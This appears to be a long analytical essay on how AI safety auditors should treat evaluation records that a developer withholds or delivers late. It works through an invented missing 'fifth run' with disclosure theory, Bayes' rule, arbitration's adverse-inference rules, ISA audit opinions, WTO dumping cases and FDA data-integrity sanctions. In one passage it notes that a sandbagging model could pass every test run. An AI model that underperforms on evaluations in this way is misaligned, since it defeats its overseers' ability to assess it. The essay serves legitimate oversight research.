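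Repeat tests work best if the developer cannot prepare the model for them. Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot in which, according to its researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Cost is the main obstacle to using a second auditor, since a full second audit at AAL-2 could add $1 million or more. It would also take up scarce experts' time and give more people access to dangerous or commercially sensitive material. Repeating a random sample of the developer's tests would be cheaper.

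Employees may know about runs that the developer deleted or never logged. In the invented example, an engineer could tell the auditor on day 11 that the fifth run had finished weeks earlier and that managers were still discussing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected whistleblowing channels and suggest bounties. A channel costs little to set up, but tips can be mistaken or malicious, and the auditor has to check them without exposing their source.

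Whistleblowing can do the employee much more harm. Like Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed him in October over how he communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. He later wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

A regulator could read the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor requested, received, tested and concluded. It might learn that the fifth run arrived on day 24 and that the auditor spent an hour on it. It could also compare many audits and notice a developer whose bad results tend to arrive late. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, set up in the United States after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, is a model for this in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power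 to inspect audits and revoke an auditor's credentials.

This kind of review would often come too late to stop a release. The regulator would also see only what the auditor had obtained, unless the law let it demand records from the developer. It would need legislation, money and technical staff whom AI companies also want to hire. California has taken a first step by passing laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio reports.

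A challenger within the audit team is probably worthwhile when a fifth run arrives late, because the auditor already knows which record to demand. If the developer has hidden a run completely, the auditor's best chance of learning that it exists is a whistleblower, and a repeat test may reveal the same danger without the record.

### The case against adversarial procedure

Making audits more like lawsuits could also make them worse, for example by delaying them. The Haeger family spent several years in disputes with Goodyear, but the auditor in the invented example has 28 days. A hearing with written arguments and an appeal could easily last longer than the audit. If the developer is allowed to release the model in the meantime, it gains from prolonging the dispute. If it has to wait, a hostile challenger can hold up a safe model by arguing over records that hardly matter. Brundage and colleagues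 prefer rapid escalation and independent mediation for disputes about access.

Developers may also become defensive. A company that expects its opponent to use every transcript against it will want lawyers to review each one first, which delays the records further. Its engineers might write down fewer doubts. The company might also ask lawyers to direct its most sensitive tests so that it can claim legal privilege over the results. During the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI's staff explained how they had selected transcripts and ran extra searches for the investigators. They may be more guarded with evaluators now that California is suing, because the state's lawyers could want the same answers.

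Hostility can also discourage auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors with little money may turn down work on the riskiest systems for fear that a company will sue them over honest findings. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even when findings are unflattering.

The most serious objection to sanctions is that developers could stop granting voluntary access. OpenAI's current assessors are due to receive model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, evaluation data and discussions with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No law yet requires OpenAI to give such access again. If sanctions apply only to companies that have agreed to an audit, they penalise the more open companies but not a competitor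 that refuses outside audits. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that the cost of audits can put responsible developers at a disadvantage if others do not take part.

This objection will be much weaker in Illinois in 2028, when large developers can no longer avoid an audit by withdrawing their cooperation. It may also overstate how cooperative the present arrangements are. Thezvi recounts that Balesni, in the week he left OpenAI, saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. The three dismissed researchers, who are in dispute with the company, argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide information.

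While access remains voluntary, auditors can adopt some adversarial methods with little risk to their relationship with the developer. A challenger inside the audit team is the easiest to try, because the challenger can argue against the safety case without confronting the developer.

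## What an auditor can infer from missing records

An auditor that cannot compel a developer to produce the fifth run can still decide what to infer from its absence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold an unjustified refusal against the developer. Whether auditors should do so depends on why records go missing. Economists have studied a similar problem in models of sellers who choose what to tell buyers, and arbitrators (private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to use) have developed conditions for drawing conclusions from withheld evidence. Both are analogies, since neither group was considering AI audits.

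### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose five developers each run the same test ten times. Their models behave dangerously in zero, one, two, three and four of the runs respectively. Each developer can show the auditor its true result or withhold it, but cannot lie.

If all five developers withheld their results, the auditor would assume that each had the average, which is two. The developers with zero and one would look better if they disclosed their results, so they do. The average among the silent developers is now three, so the one with two discloses as well. That raises the average to 3.5, so the developer with three discloses too. Only the developer with four is still silent, and the auditor can infer its result. Economists call this process unravelling.

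Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. A salesman wants to sell as much as possible to a buyer who doesn't know how good the product is. He can report his data precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he can't report it falsely. If the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Because he can always choose full disclosure, he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. A buyer who understands his motives also won't overestimate the product on average, so the estimate can never be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding data. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, and Grossman's article on warranties and product quality also appeared in 1981.

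The buyer in this model assumes the worst that a vague report allows. If a developer told an auditor who reasoned this way that "at most one" of its five runs was dangerous, the auditor would conclude that exactly one was.

Unravelling needs strong assumptions. Disclosure has to be free, but a developer may have to spend staff time removing trade secrets and hazardous details from a transcript. The buyer must also be able to check what Milgrom describes as the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer could not verify, but he did not work out the consequences. An auditor has the same problem as that buyer when it sees five clean runs and cannot tell whether the developer did ten.

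### When there may be nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, modelled a related problem in 1985, in which a company's manager may or may not have information about its value. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Unravelling therefore stops partway, with managers disclosing good news and withholding bad news.

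Suppose, as an invented example, that safety scores run from 0 to 100, that every score is equally likely, and that a developer has a 50% chance of having a score. The developer will disclose any score above about 41 and withhold the rest. The silent developers are then those with no score, whose models would average 50, and those hiding scores, which average about 21. The average across both groups is about 41, which is what an auditor would assume about a silent developer, so a developer with a lower score does better by staying silent. If the chance that a score exists rises to 90%, the cut-off falls to about 24. If the auditor is certain that a score exists, the cut-off falls to zero and unravelling is complete, with every score disclosed.

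An auditor can draw a stronger conclusion from silence if it first establishes that the record exists. This is fairly easy for the fifth run, because the developer cites five runs in its own safety case, though the developer could still claim that it had lost the transcript. The auditor could infer nothing from silence about a sixth run that nobody has mentioned.

People may also be less sceptical than these models assume. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they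 got repeated feedback, so withholding bad news seems to have been sensible.

Professional auditors may do better than people in a simple game, since their job includes doubting what clients tell them. But the finding about feedback is concerning, because auditors seldom learn what a withheld record contained.

### How far a missing record should raise suspicion

An auditor can put a rough number on its suspicion using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. All inputs in the calculations below are invented.

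Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose developers withhold the relevant record 50% of the time if their model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe, and developers withhold the records of 10 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. If the developer withholds the record, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore 10 in 18, or about 56%.

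If developers withheld records at the same rate for both kinds of model, the probability would stay at 20%. At a rate of 10%, for example, they would withhold the records of two dangerous models and eight safe ones. An auditor that wrongly assumed equal rates would be too trusting, like many of the receivers in the experiment.

The result depends on the ratio between the two withholding rates, not on how high they are:

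odds of danger after withholding = odds before × (withholding rate if dangerous ÷ withholding rate if safe)

Here the odds before are 1 to 4 and the ratio is 5, so the odds afterwards are 5 to 4, or a probability of 56%. Rates of 5% and 1% would give the same result because their ratio is also 5. If developers of dangerous models were only twice as likely to withhold the record, the probability would be 33%. With a prior of 5% and the original rates, withholding would raise the probability to only 21%.

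Accidental losses bring the ratio closer to one. The original rates could arise if technical faults made 10% of all records unavailable and developers deliberately withheld another 40% of the records of dangerous models. If faults affected 30% of records instead, the two rates would be 70% and 30%, and the probability of danger would be only 37%. A missing file would therefore be weaker evidence against a developer with unreliable storage than against one with good storage. If auditors relied on inference alone, developers would have a reason to keep bad records, so developers need a separate duty to keep good ones.

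### Four clean runs and a missing fifth

A missing run can also change how strong the evidence from the remaining runs is. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, that a dangerous model crosses the danger threshold in 30% of runs, that the runs are independent, and that a safe model never crosses it. The chance that a dangerous model produces four clean runs is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%, so about 4.8 of the dangerous models and all 80 safe ones would pass. If the auditor ignores the missing run, four clean runs therefore lower the probability of danger from 20% to 5.7%.

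Now suppose that the developer makes five runs and always drops the worst. The auditor will see four clean runs whenever the model crosses the threshold no more than once. For a dangerous model, the chance of no crossings is about 17% and the chance of exactly one is 36%, or 53% in total. About 10.6 of the 20 dangerous models would pass, along with the 80 safe ones, so a model that passes has an 11.7% chance of being dangerous, about twice as high as before, even though the auditor sees the same four transcripts.

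Milgrom analysed similar selection, in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. By that assumption, if every reported run is clean, an unreported run may be clean or dangerous, so the four clean runs are still some evidence of safety.

The assumption about why the fifth run is missing largely determines the result:

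| Why the auditor has only four clean runs out of five | Probability that the model is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| A fault lost the fifth run, regardless of its result | 5.7% |
| The developer always drops the worst run, even if all five are clean | 11.7% |
| The developer hides every dangerous run, and faults also lose 10% of records regardless of their results | 18.2% |
| The developer hides every dangerous run and never loses a record | 100% |

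In the 18.2% case, the missing fifth run cancels nearly all the reassurance from the four clean ones. In the 100% case, only a dangerous result could explain the gap, so silence is as informative as it is in the unravelling argument. If the developer always drops a run, the figure is much lower because the gap would appear even if the model were safe.

The total number of runs also matters. If the developer had made ten runs and shown the auditor the four best, the probability would be 19.8%, and the four clean transcripts would be almost worthless. An auditor therefore needs to know how many runs the developer made and how it chose which ones to share. The researchers who received OpenAI's selected transcripts needed the same information.

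The figures also assume that safe models never cross the threshold, so one dangerous run is conclusive. If the test sometimes gave false alarms, a hidden bad run would prove less. The example also treats runs as independent, but a sandbagging model might pass all of them for the same reason. Four clean runs would then be weaker evidence than even the 11.7% figure implies.

When the fifth run arrives on day 24, the auditor no longer has to guess its result. The probability of danger falls to 4.0% if the record is genuine and the run was clean, and rises to 100% if the run crossed the threshold.

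### What arbitrators require

Calculations like these give an auditor no rule for when suspicion justifies a formal finding against the developer, but arbitrators have had to develop one. *Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration* (Duggal, 2019) points out that investor-state tribunals have no police powers, and that adverse inferences are one way to make the parties take part in good faith. An auditor working under a contract has a similar problem.

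The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020) apply when the parties agree to them or the tribunal adopts them. Under Article 9.6, if a party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce a document, the tribunal may, but need not, infer that the document would have hurt that party's case. The tribunal can draw this inference only if it ordered the party to produce the document or the party did not object in time to the other side's request for it.

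The request must identify a document or a narrow category of documents, explain why they are relevant and material, and give reasons for believing that the other party has them. Van Houtte (2009) notes in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration* that the rules could also be read as requiring a tribunal order in every case. At least one court has taken the broader view. In a case described by Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017), the respondents had not objected to a clear request for audit reports, and the court held that the tribunal could draw an adverse inference without first ordering production.

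A good reason for refusing rules out the inference, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2018). Accepted reasons include legal privilege, an unreasonable burden, compelling commercial or technical confidentiality, and the loss or destruction of the document. A party that claims to have lost a document must show that the loss is reasonably likely. It doesn't need full proof because proving a negative may be impossible, according to a commentary from the International Bar Association (2021). Van Houtte adds that a tribunal should not draw the inference if the party shows it was not responsible for the loss. Rule 37(e) in the American federal courts is more lenient towards careless parties because it requires intent.

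The International Bar Association suggests that when a document is confidential, a tribunal can order a redacted copy or appoint an independent expert to read it and report on its non-confidential content. A developer that refused even such an arrangement would have a weaker excuse for withholding the document.

The tribunal also needs a reasonably clear idea of what the missing document would show. Van Houtte describes a case against Iran in which the claimant asked the tribunal to infer from Iran's failure to produce a company's share register that she owned shares in the company. The tribunal refused. Iranian law did not require companies to register transfers of that type of share, so the register might not have shown who owned them.

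A 1996 award that she quotes is closer to an AI audit because it concerned records of experiments. One company accused another of misusing its confidential information. The accused company refused to produce its experimental files, which would have shown when its experiments began and how much it had used the information. After a formal request and a warning, the tribunal inferred that the experiments had begun while three of the accuser's trade secrets were still secret, and that the accused company had misused confidential information.

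Even a justified inference has limited weight. Van Houtte regards it as indirect evidence that cannot win a case by itself. It must be consistent with the other evidence, and a tribunal cannot use it to fill in details it could only guess. According to *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration*, the logic of an adverse inference is strongest when nothing else reasonably explains the missing evidence. The article also questions whether adverse inferences are a realistic way to encourage parties in general to produce evidence.

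Arbitrators also have reason to be cautious because, as Duggal argues, parties are unlikely to consent to arbitration if tribunals use inferences so aggressively that they often make false findings. A developer could similarly avoid voluntary audits if it expected an auditor to treat every missing file as proof of danger. But Duggal quotes the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, which supports a freer use of inferences when one side has exclusive control over the place where the evidence would be. AI developers usually have that kind of control over their evaluation records.

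Sometimes a tribunal can decide against a party without inferring anything about the missing document. In *Europe Cement v. Turkey*, also described by Duggal, the claimant had to prove that it owned shares in a company. The tribunal ordered it to submit the share documents for inspection, and it admitted that it could not. The tribunal dismissed the case because the claimant had not met its burden of proof. Similarly, if a developer claims five clean runs but produces records of only four, then whatever happened in the fifth, it has not proved its claim.

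### Applying the conditions to the fifth run

On day 11, the fifth run is one day late and the auditor has no explanation. The arbitrators' conditions apply as follows:

| Condition | Is it met on day 11? |
| --- | --- |
| A specific request | Probably. The auditor asked for all the records behind three grounds, which is broad, but the safety case identifies the five runs in ground A |
| Relevance and materiality | Yes. Ground A rests on only five runs |
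| Existence and control | Partly. The developer cites the run, but a fault may have destroyed the transcript |
| An opportunity to object or explain | Not yet. The auditor should ask for the reason |
| No satisfactory explanation | Unknown. A storage fault, a security review and concealment are all possible |
| Reasonably certain content | Only in outline. The auditor could infer that the model crossed the threshold, but not what it did |
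| Consistency with the other evidence | Yes. A dangerous model has about a 24% chance of producing the four clean runs |
| A warning and an opportunity to rebut | Not yet. The auditor should state exactly what it intends to infer |

An adverse inference on day 11 would therefore be premature. The auditor should first write to the developer to ask why the transcript is missing and warn that it may conclude that the model crossed the threshold in the fifth run, so that the developer has a specific claim to answer. A developer that has lost the transcript could rebut the inference with error logs from the storage system, a score recorded at the time, or a repeat of the test under the auditor's supervision.

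The developer's answer may rule out some innocent explanations. If the developer blames a storage fault but its engineers were discussing the transcript on day 12, the fault cannot explain why the auditor didn't get it. If the developer cites a security review, the auditor can offer to read the file on the developer's premises. If the developer then refuses without giving a further reason, the remaining conditions would be nearly met.

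In the invented example, the transcript arrives on day 24. Article 9.6 concerns failure to produce a document, so it does not clearly cover one that arrives late. The auditor also no longer needs to infer the result, because the transcript is available to read. The delay may still be a reason to check whether anyone altered the file and to look more closely at the developer's other records.

If the transcript had not arrived by day 28, and the developer had ignored the warning, the auditor would have had good grounds to infer that the fifth run was dangerous. That inference would still be weaker evidence than the transcript. The auditor would also both request the record and judge the refusal, roles that arbitration usually separates. Under the International Bar Association's rules, the tribunal settles disputes over what its appointed expert may see. The expert must record in the report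 any failure to comply with a proper request and describe its effect on the issue under examination. An auditor could similarly report the missing fifth run and its effect on ground A separately from any inference about the result. Readers who reject the inference could then still see what evidence was missing.

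## How other regulators and auditors decide how far a sanction reaches

After an auditor reports that the fifth run is missing, it still has to decide how much of the developer's other evidence to believe. Financial auditors, trade authorities and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all have written rules for similar problems. These rules were not designed for AI, so they are only analogies, and they deal with different failures. A financial auditor usually cannot get the evidence, a trade authority receives answers late or not at all, and the FDA's harshest measures are for data it cannot trust.

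### Financial audit

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material errors. In much of the world, auditors follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national bodies adopt with small changes. ISA 705 covers cases where the auditor cannot give a clean opinion, including scope limitations, where the auditor cannot obtain enough evidence. A fire may have destroyed the ledgers, the company may have hired the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count, or managers may have stopped the auditor from writing to a customer. If the auditor can get equivalent evidence another way, it has no limitation to report.

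The type of opinion depends partly on whether the accounts are wrong or the auditor merely cannot check them, as FRC's *ISA (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)* (2016) explains. It also depends on how far the effects could spread. A table from AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditing, gives the four combinations:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
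| The accounts contain a material error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor that lacks evidence considers the possible effects of errors it may have missed, so it does not have to find any. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), these effects are pervasive if, in the auditor's judgment, they meet any of three conditions:

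- they are not confined to specific elements, accounts or items;
- they are confined in this way, but represent or could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts;
- they concern disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding of the accounts.

Suppose a retailer has $200 million of assets and its auditor treats errors above $2 million as material. A flood destroys the records of a warehouse whose stock the retailer values at $10 million. The auditor cannot check that figure, but a qualified opinion is probably enough because the gap affects only one item, worth 5% of the assets. If the flood had destroyed the records of $150 million of stock, the gap would still affect only one item, but the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion because that item makes up most of the assets. The auditor would also disclaim an opinion if it could not rely on the software that records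 every sale, since the errors could be almost anywhere in the accounts.

A disclaimer also affects the parts of the accounts that the auditor was able to check. Under ISA 705, an auditor that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Even if the retailer's cash balance were beyond doubt, the auditor could not give a clean opinion on it in that report.

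The table does not include fault, so a flood and a refusal to provide evidence lead to the same opinion if they leave the same gap. A refusal should also make the auditor more alert to fraud. If managers impose a limit after the auditor has accepted the work, the auditor must ask them to remove it. If they refuse, the auditor must tell the board and look for other evidence. If the possible effects are pervasive and a qualified opinion would be inadequate, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

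### When an auditor cannot trust the managers

Honesty matters much more under ISA 580, which covers written representations, the signed statements in which managers confirm, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. The auditor has to rely partly on these statements because testing the files cannot prove that they are complete.

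If managers refuse to sign a statement the auditor has asked for, the auditor must discuss the refusal with them, reconsider their integrity, and consider what the refusal implies for the reliability of the audit evidence in general, according to ICAEW's *Written representations in an ISA audit*. A single refusal can therefore cast doubt on unrelated documents.

Under the AUASB's Australian version of the standard, the auditor must disclaim an opinion if managers refuse to make basic statements about the accounts and the completeness of the information, or if the auditor doubts their integrity so much that those statements are unreliable. In either case, the auditor does not have to decide separately whether the gap is pervasive.

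The accounting firm EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, in October 2024 over this kind of distrust. During its first audit of the company, EY had raised concerns in late July about governance, transparency and internal controls, which led the board to appoint a special committee to investigate. Information from that review made EY question whether the company was committed to "integrity and ethical values", according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

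EY then resigned in the middle of the audit. In its letter, quoted in Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on representations from the managers or the board's audit committee and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". ISA 580 did not apply because EY was working under American standards, but EY's reasoning was similar. EY did not publicly identify a false figure. Super Micro said at the time that it did not expect to restate its accounts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024).

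In December 2024 Super Micro announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by the managers or the board, and that the facts it examined did not support EY's stated reasons for resigning. The committee still recommended replacing the chief financial officer. In February 2025 the next auditor, BDO, gave a clean opinion on the accounts but an adverse opinion on internal controls.

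EY had to decide whether to sign with the evidence it had in October. BDO had several more months and a finished investigation, and although the accounts passed, it agreed that the controls were inadequate. An auditor can have good reason to distrust all of a company's figures even if they later turn out to be right.

Recovering from a qualified opinion can be fairly simple because the opinion covers one set of accounts. The company can get a clean opinion the next year if it produces the evidence and the old gap no longer affects the figures. If the auditor resigns, the company has to find another firm willing to repeat the work. Super Micro also risked losing its place on the Nasdaq stock exchange. It hired BDO and submitted a compliance plan about a week before its grace period was due to end, according to Fortune (2024).

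### Trade law

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. If dumped imports harm a domestic industry, the importing country can impose a duty of up to the dumping margin, which is the difference between the normal value and the export price. The investigating authority needs sales and cost figures to calculate this margin, but the exporter holds them and is usually outside the jurisdiction of the importing country's courts.

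The World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets an investigating authority decide a case without the exporter's figures. Under Article 6.8, the authority may use the "facts available" if a company refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it "within a reasonable period", or significantly impedes the investigation. Annex II requires the authority to warn companies in advance that it may do so.

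The US Department of Commerce can apply facts available partially or totally. In a partial application, it replaces only the missing figures and uses the company's own data for the rest. In a total application, it sets aside everything the company submitted and bases the whole margin on other sources, which can include the complaint by the company's American competitors.

In an invented example, an exporter sells 1,000 tons of steel, all at the same price. Its records for 950 tons are sound and show a margin of 10%, but it has no usable records for the other 50 tons. The only other figure is a margin of 60% from the competitors' complaint. If Commerce applies partial facts available, it uses the 60% margin for only those 50 tons, and the overall margin rises to 12.5%. If it applies total facts available, the margin on all the steel is 60%.

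Annex II favours the narrow approach. An authority should take into account information that it can verify and use without undue difficulty, provided the company supplied it on time and in the requested format. It may not discard information just because it is "not ideal in all respects" if the company acted to the best of its ability. Commerce tends to use total facts available when the gaps affect too much of the calculation for the remaining data to give a reliable margin, or when it finds the company's records unreliable throughout.

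Fault affects which facts the authority chooses. Under section 1677e of title 19 of the US Code, the US Department of Commerce fills gaps in the record regardless of who caused them. It may choose facts adverse to the company only if the company failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability". The reasoning is the same as for adverse inferences in arbitration, but Commerce can use the inference directly to set a higher duty.

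### The late figures in US – Hot-Rolled Steel

The leading dispute about late data began in October 1998, when Commerce started investigating hot-rolled steel from Japan. Mills price some coils by their actual weight and others by a "theoretical" weight calculated from their dimensions. Commerce asked for a factor to convert between the two. Two producers, Nippon Steel and NKK, returned their questionnaires on time but left the factor out. Nippon Steel said it could not calculate the factor, and NKK called the task "impracticable or impossible".

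In its preliminary decision on February 19, 1999, Commerce used adverse facts for the sales by theoretical weight, which were a small share of each company's sales and less than 1% of NKK's home-market sales. Four days later, both companies supplied a conversion factor. Nippon Steel had found the actual weights in a factory database while preparing for Commerce's inspection. NKK had noticed that Commerce accepted a "best estimate" from another producer, Kawasaki Steel, and submitted its own.

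In April Commerce rejected both factors as late, even though it had already verified NKK's. It returned one copy to each company and said it would remove the others from the record. The companies also had to resubmit any document that mentioned the figures. The sanction was still narrow, because Commerce used the companies' data on all their other sales.

Japan challenged the decision at the WTO, whose Appellate Body gave the final ruling in the WTO's *United States* (2001), usually known as *US – Hot-Rolled Steel*. The United States argued that the companies had been given 87 days and that enforcing reasonable deadlines keeps the process predictable. The Appellate Body agreed that authorities need deadlines, because without them they would cede control of their investigations to the companies. But it held that if information arrives within a reasonable period, an authority may not reject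 it solely because it missed the deadline. It listed six factors for judging what is reasonable, which the facts of the case help to explain:

| Factor | Facts in the steel case |
| --- | --- |
| Nature and quantity of the information | One conversion factor from each company, affecting a small share of its sales |
| The exporter's difficulty in obtaining it | Nippon Steel's weights were in a separate factory database; NKK needed only an estimate |
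| Whether the authority can verify it and use it easily | Commerce had verified NKK's factor but not Nippon Steel's |
| Likely prejudice to other parties | The American complainants had asked Commerce to reject the factors |
| Effect on the speed of the investigation | The final decision was still about ten weeks away |
| Number of days late | 29 days after the deadline for the second questionnaire |

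The Appellate Body ruled against the United States because Commerce had considered only the date. It did not weigh these facts itself, and it noted that Commerce might still have been entitled to reject the late figures after a proper assessment. Several of the six factors, including the explanation for the delay, the prejudice to others and the disruption, resemble those in the *Southern States* test used in American courts. That test does not include verifiability, which matters here because the authority itself will use the figures, with no opposing lawyer to test them.

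In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a U.S. federal appeals court took a harder view of Nippon Steel's conduct and upheld the adverse inference over the same missing factor. It held that Commerce did not have to show intent, and that a company does not act to the best of its ability if it is careless or keeps inadequate records. Nippon Steel had told Commerce it could not calculate the factor, although the components were in its own database.

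### Kawasaki's missing data

The same WTO ruling considered how hard a company has to try to get data held by another firm. Kawasaki sold much of its exported steel to California Steel Industries, a firm it half owned. Commerce wanted that firm's resale prices and costs, but the firm was one of the American complainants. Kawasaki or its lawyers met a representative of the firm and sent five letters over 13 weeks. The firm first indicated it would help and later refused. Kawasaki reported the problem to Commerce, which kept telling it to get the data and never asked the firm directly.

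Commerce decided that Kawasaki had not cooperated fully and used adverse facts for those sales, which significantly raised its overall margin, to a final 67.14%, compared with 19.65% for Nippon Steel and 17.86% for NKK. The American side had a reasonable argument, because Kawasaki had not asked its joint-venture partner for help or used contractual rights that might have forced the firm to produce the data.

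The Appellate Body nevertheless ruled for Japan. It accepted that authorities can expect "a very significant degree of effort" from companies, but said cooperation requires work from both sides. A company can cooperate and still fail to obtain the information. If a company reports genuine difficulties and the authority ignores them, the authority cannot blame the company for not cooperating. The ruling left open whether an authority may deliberately choose adverse facts at all.

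Kawasaki's high margin also affected companies that had done nothing wrong. Commerce gave all the Japanese producers it had not investigated a rate of 29.30%, the weighted average of the three margins. Article 9.4 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement requires authorities to exclude margins based on facts available from such a rate. American law excluded only margins based entirely on facts available, and the WTO found that this breached the agreement. The United States objected that some use of facts available is so common that a strict rule would often leave no margins to average.

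During an investigation, a company can ask for more time, and the authority should grant it where practicable if the company shows cause. Afterwards, an exporter to the United States can ask for an annual review of its duty, provide complete records and receive a new margin. It does not have to reform its management first, though it may need better records to pass.

### The FDA's Application Integrity Policy

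The FDA adopted its widest sanctions after a scandal over generic drugs. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from drug companies and that eleven companies had submitted false data, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The agency responded with what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy.

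The FDA invokes its *Application Integrity Policy* when a pattern or practice of "wrongful acts" raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. It then stops its scientific review of the affected applications until it has checked whether their data are valid. The policy's procedure for staff allows them to apply this measure to one application, several or all of them, including all those from a particular factory.

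When the doubts concern a single application, the FDA normally handles them through ordinary review, for instance by refusing approval. It uses the policy for a single application only if ordinary review is inadequate. This generally means the problem lies in the company's systems or staff, such as a lack of quality checks, poorly trained employees, or people the FDA cannot trust. Such problems can undermine confidence in anything the company submits. If the doubts extend to other applications, the FDA should apply the policy to those too, even if it has not yet found a false statement in them.

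One commenter on the draft policy objected that a pause would amount to a ban that Congress had not authorised. The commenter wanted the FDA to leave alone new drug applications that the misconduct had not directly or substantially affected. In FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), the agency replied that it could still approve the paused applications later. It added that, in its experience, every company that had given gratuities to FDA employees turned out to have submitted fraudulent data. In most cases where the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it later found more in others from the same company.

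This is better evidence for a broad sanction than a general suspicion that dishonest companies cheat more than once. But it came from a group of generic drug makers already under investigation, so it does not show how often one error in an ordinary company's file means there are others.

The FDA does not have to prove intent. Its definition of a wrongful act includes omitting a material fact and a pattern of errors caused by incompetence or negligence. It rejected a request to exempt unintentional mistakes, reasoning that sloppy data can be as unreliable as fraudulent data. However, the FDA may let a company correct a single clerical error without filing a new application.

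If a study's data are fraudulent, however, the company ordinarily has to withdraw the application and submit a new one instead of just replacing the study, even if the study was not central to the approval. The company's chief executive or an official of similar rank should certify that the new application is truthful.

During the pause, the FDA can still review a product that is medically necessary or promises an important advance, because patients would otherwise bear much of the burden of the company's misconduct. It also continues to review reports of harmful side effects.

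To get the policy lifted, a company normally has to let a qualified outside consultant search for all its wrongful acts, withdraw questionable applications and carry out a plan to prevent a recurrence. It must also remove anyone who may have been involved from positions of authority over its dealings with the FDA. The FDA then inspects the company again. It should not lift the policy for only some of the covered applications.

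Recovery can take years. Diagnostic Products Corporation spent about 18 months on FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, and Hill Dermaceuticals spent ten years on it. The agency added Ranbaxy's site at Paonta Sahib, India, in February 2009, and the site was still listed in August 2026. Five of the eleven firms on the list at that time were out of business.

### Refusing a laboratory's data

Drug and device makers often pay outside laboratories to run their tests. When the FDA stops trusting a laboratory, it can reject that laboratory's data in every application that relies on it. The sanction also reaches manufacturers that may not have known about the problem, though the FDA holds them responsible for checking the data they submit.

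In June 2024 the FDA rejected all clinical and bioanalytical studies by Synapse Labs, an Indian company that tested whether generic drugs work in the body like their brand-name equivalents. The agency had found unexplained anomalies indicating falsification in data from several applications. In *Clinical and Bioanalytical Studies Conducted by Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd. are Unacceptable* (2024), it told manufacturers to use a different laboratory to repeat any study that was essential to an approval.

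The FDA imposed a narrower sanction on another Indian laboratory, Raptim Research. After inspections between 2019 and 2023, an exchange of letters and a meeting, the FDA concluded that Raptim had created false data in its in vitro studies, which take place outside the body. FDA's *Certain studies conducted by Raptim Research Pvt. Ltd. are unacceptable* (2025) rejects all those studies, but lets reviewers decide case by case about studies in living subjects. A manufacturer can try to save one of these by justifying the data, reanalysing the samples or running a new study. The blanket rejection thus covers one type of study, which is more than the individual results the FDA had found to be false but less than the laboratory's whole output.

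The FDA imposed its broadest sanction on two Chinese laboratories that test medical devices, Mid-Link and SDWH. In September 2024 it sent them warning letters about poor oversight and animal care. In May 2025, after finding copied and falsified results, it announced that it would reject all study data from both (Bloomberg Law, *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China*, 2025). The refusal lasts until the laboratories have adequately addressed the problems, according to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*.

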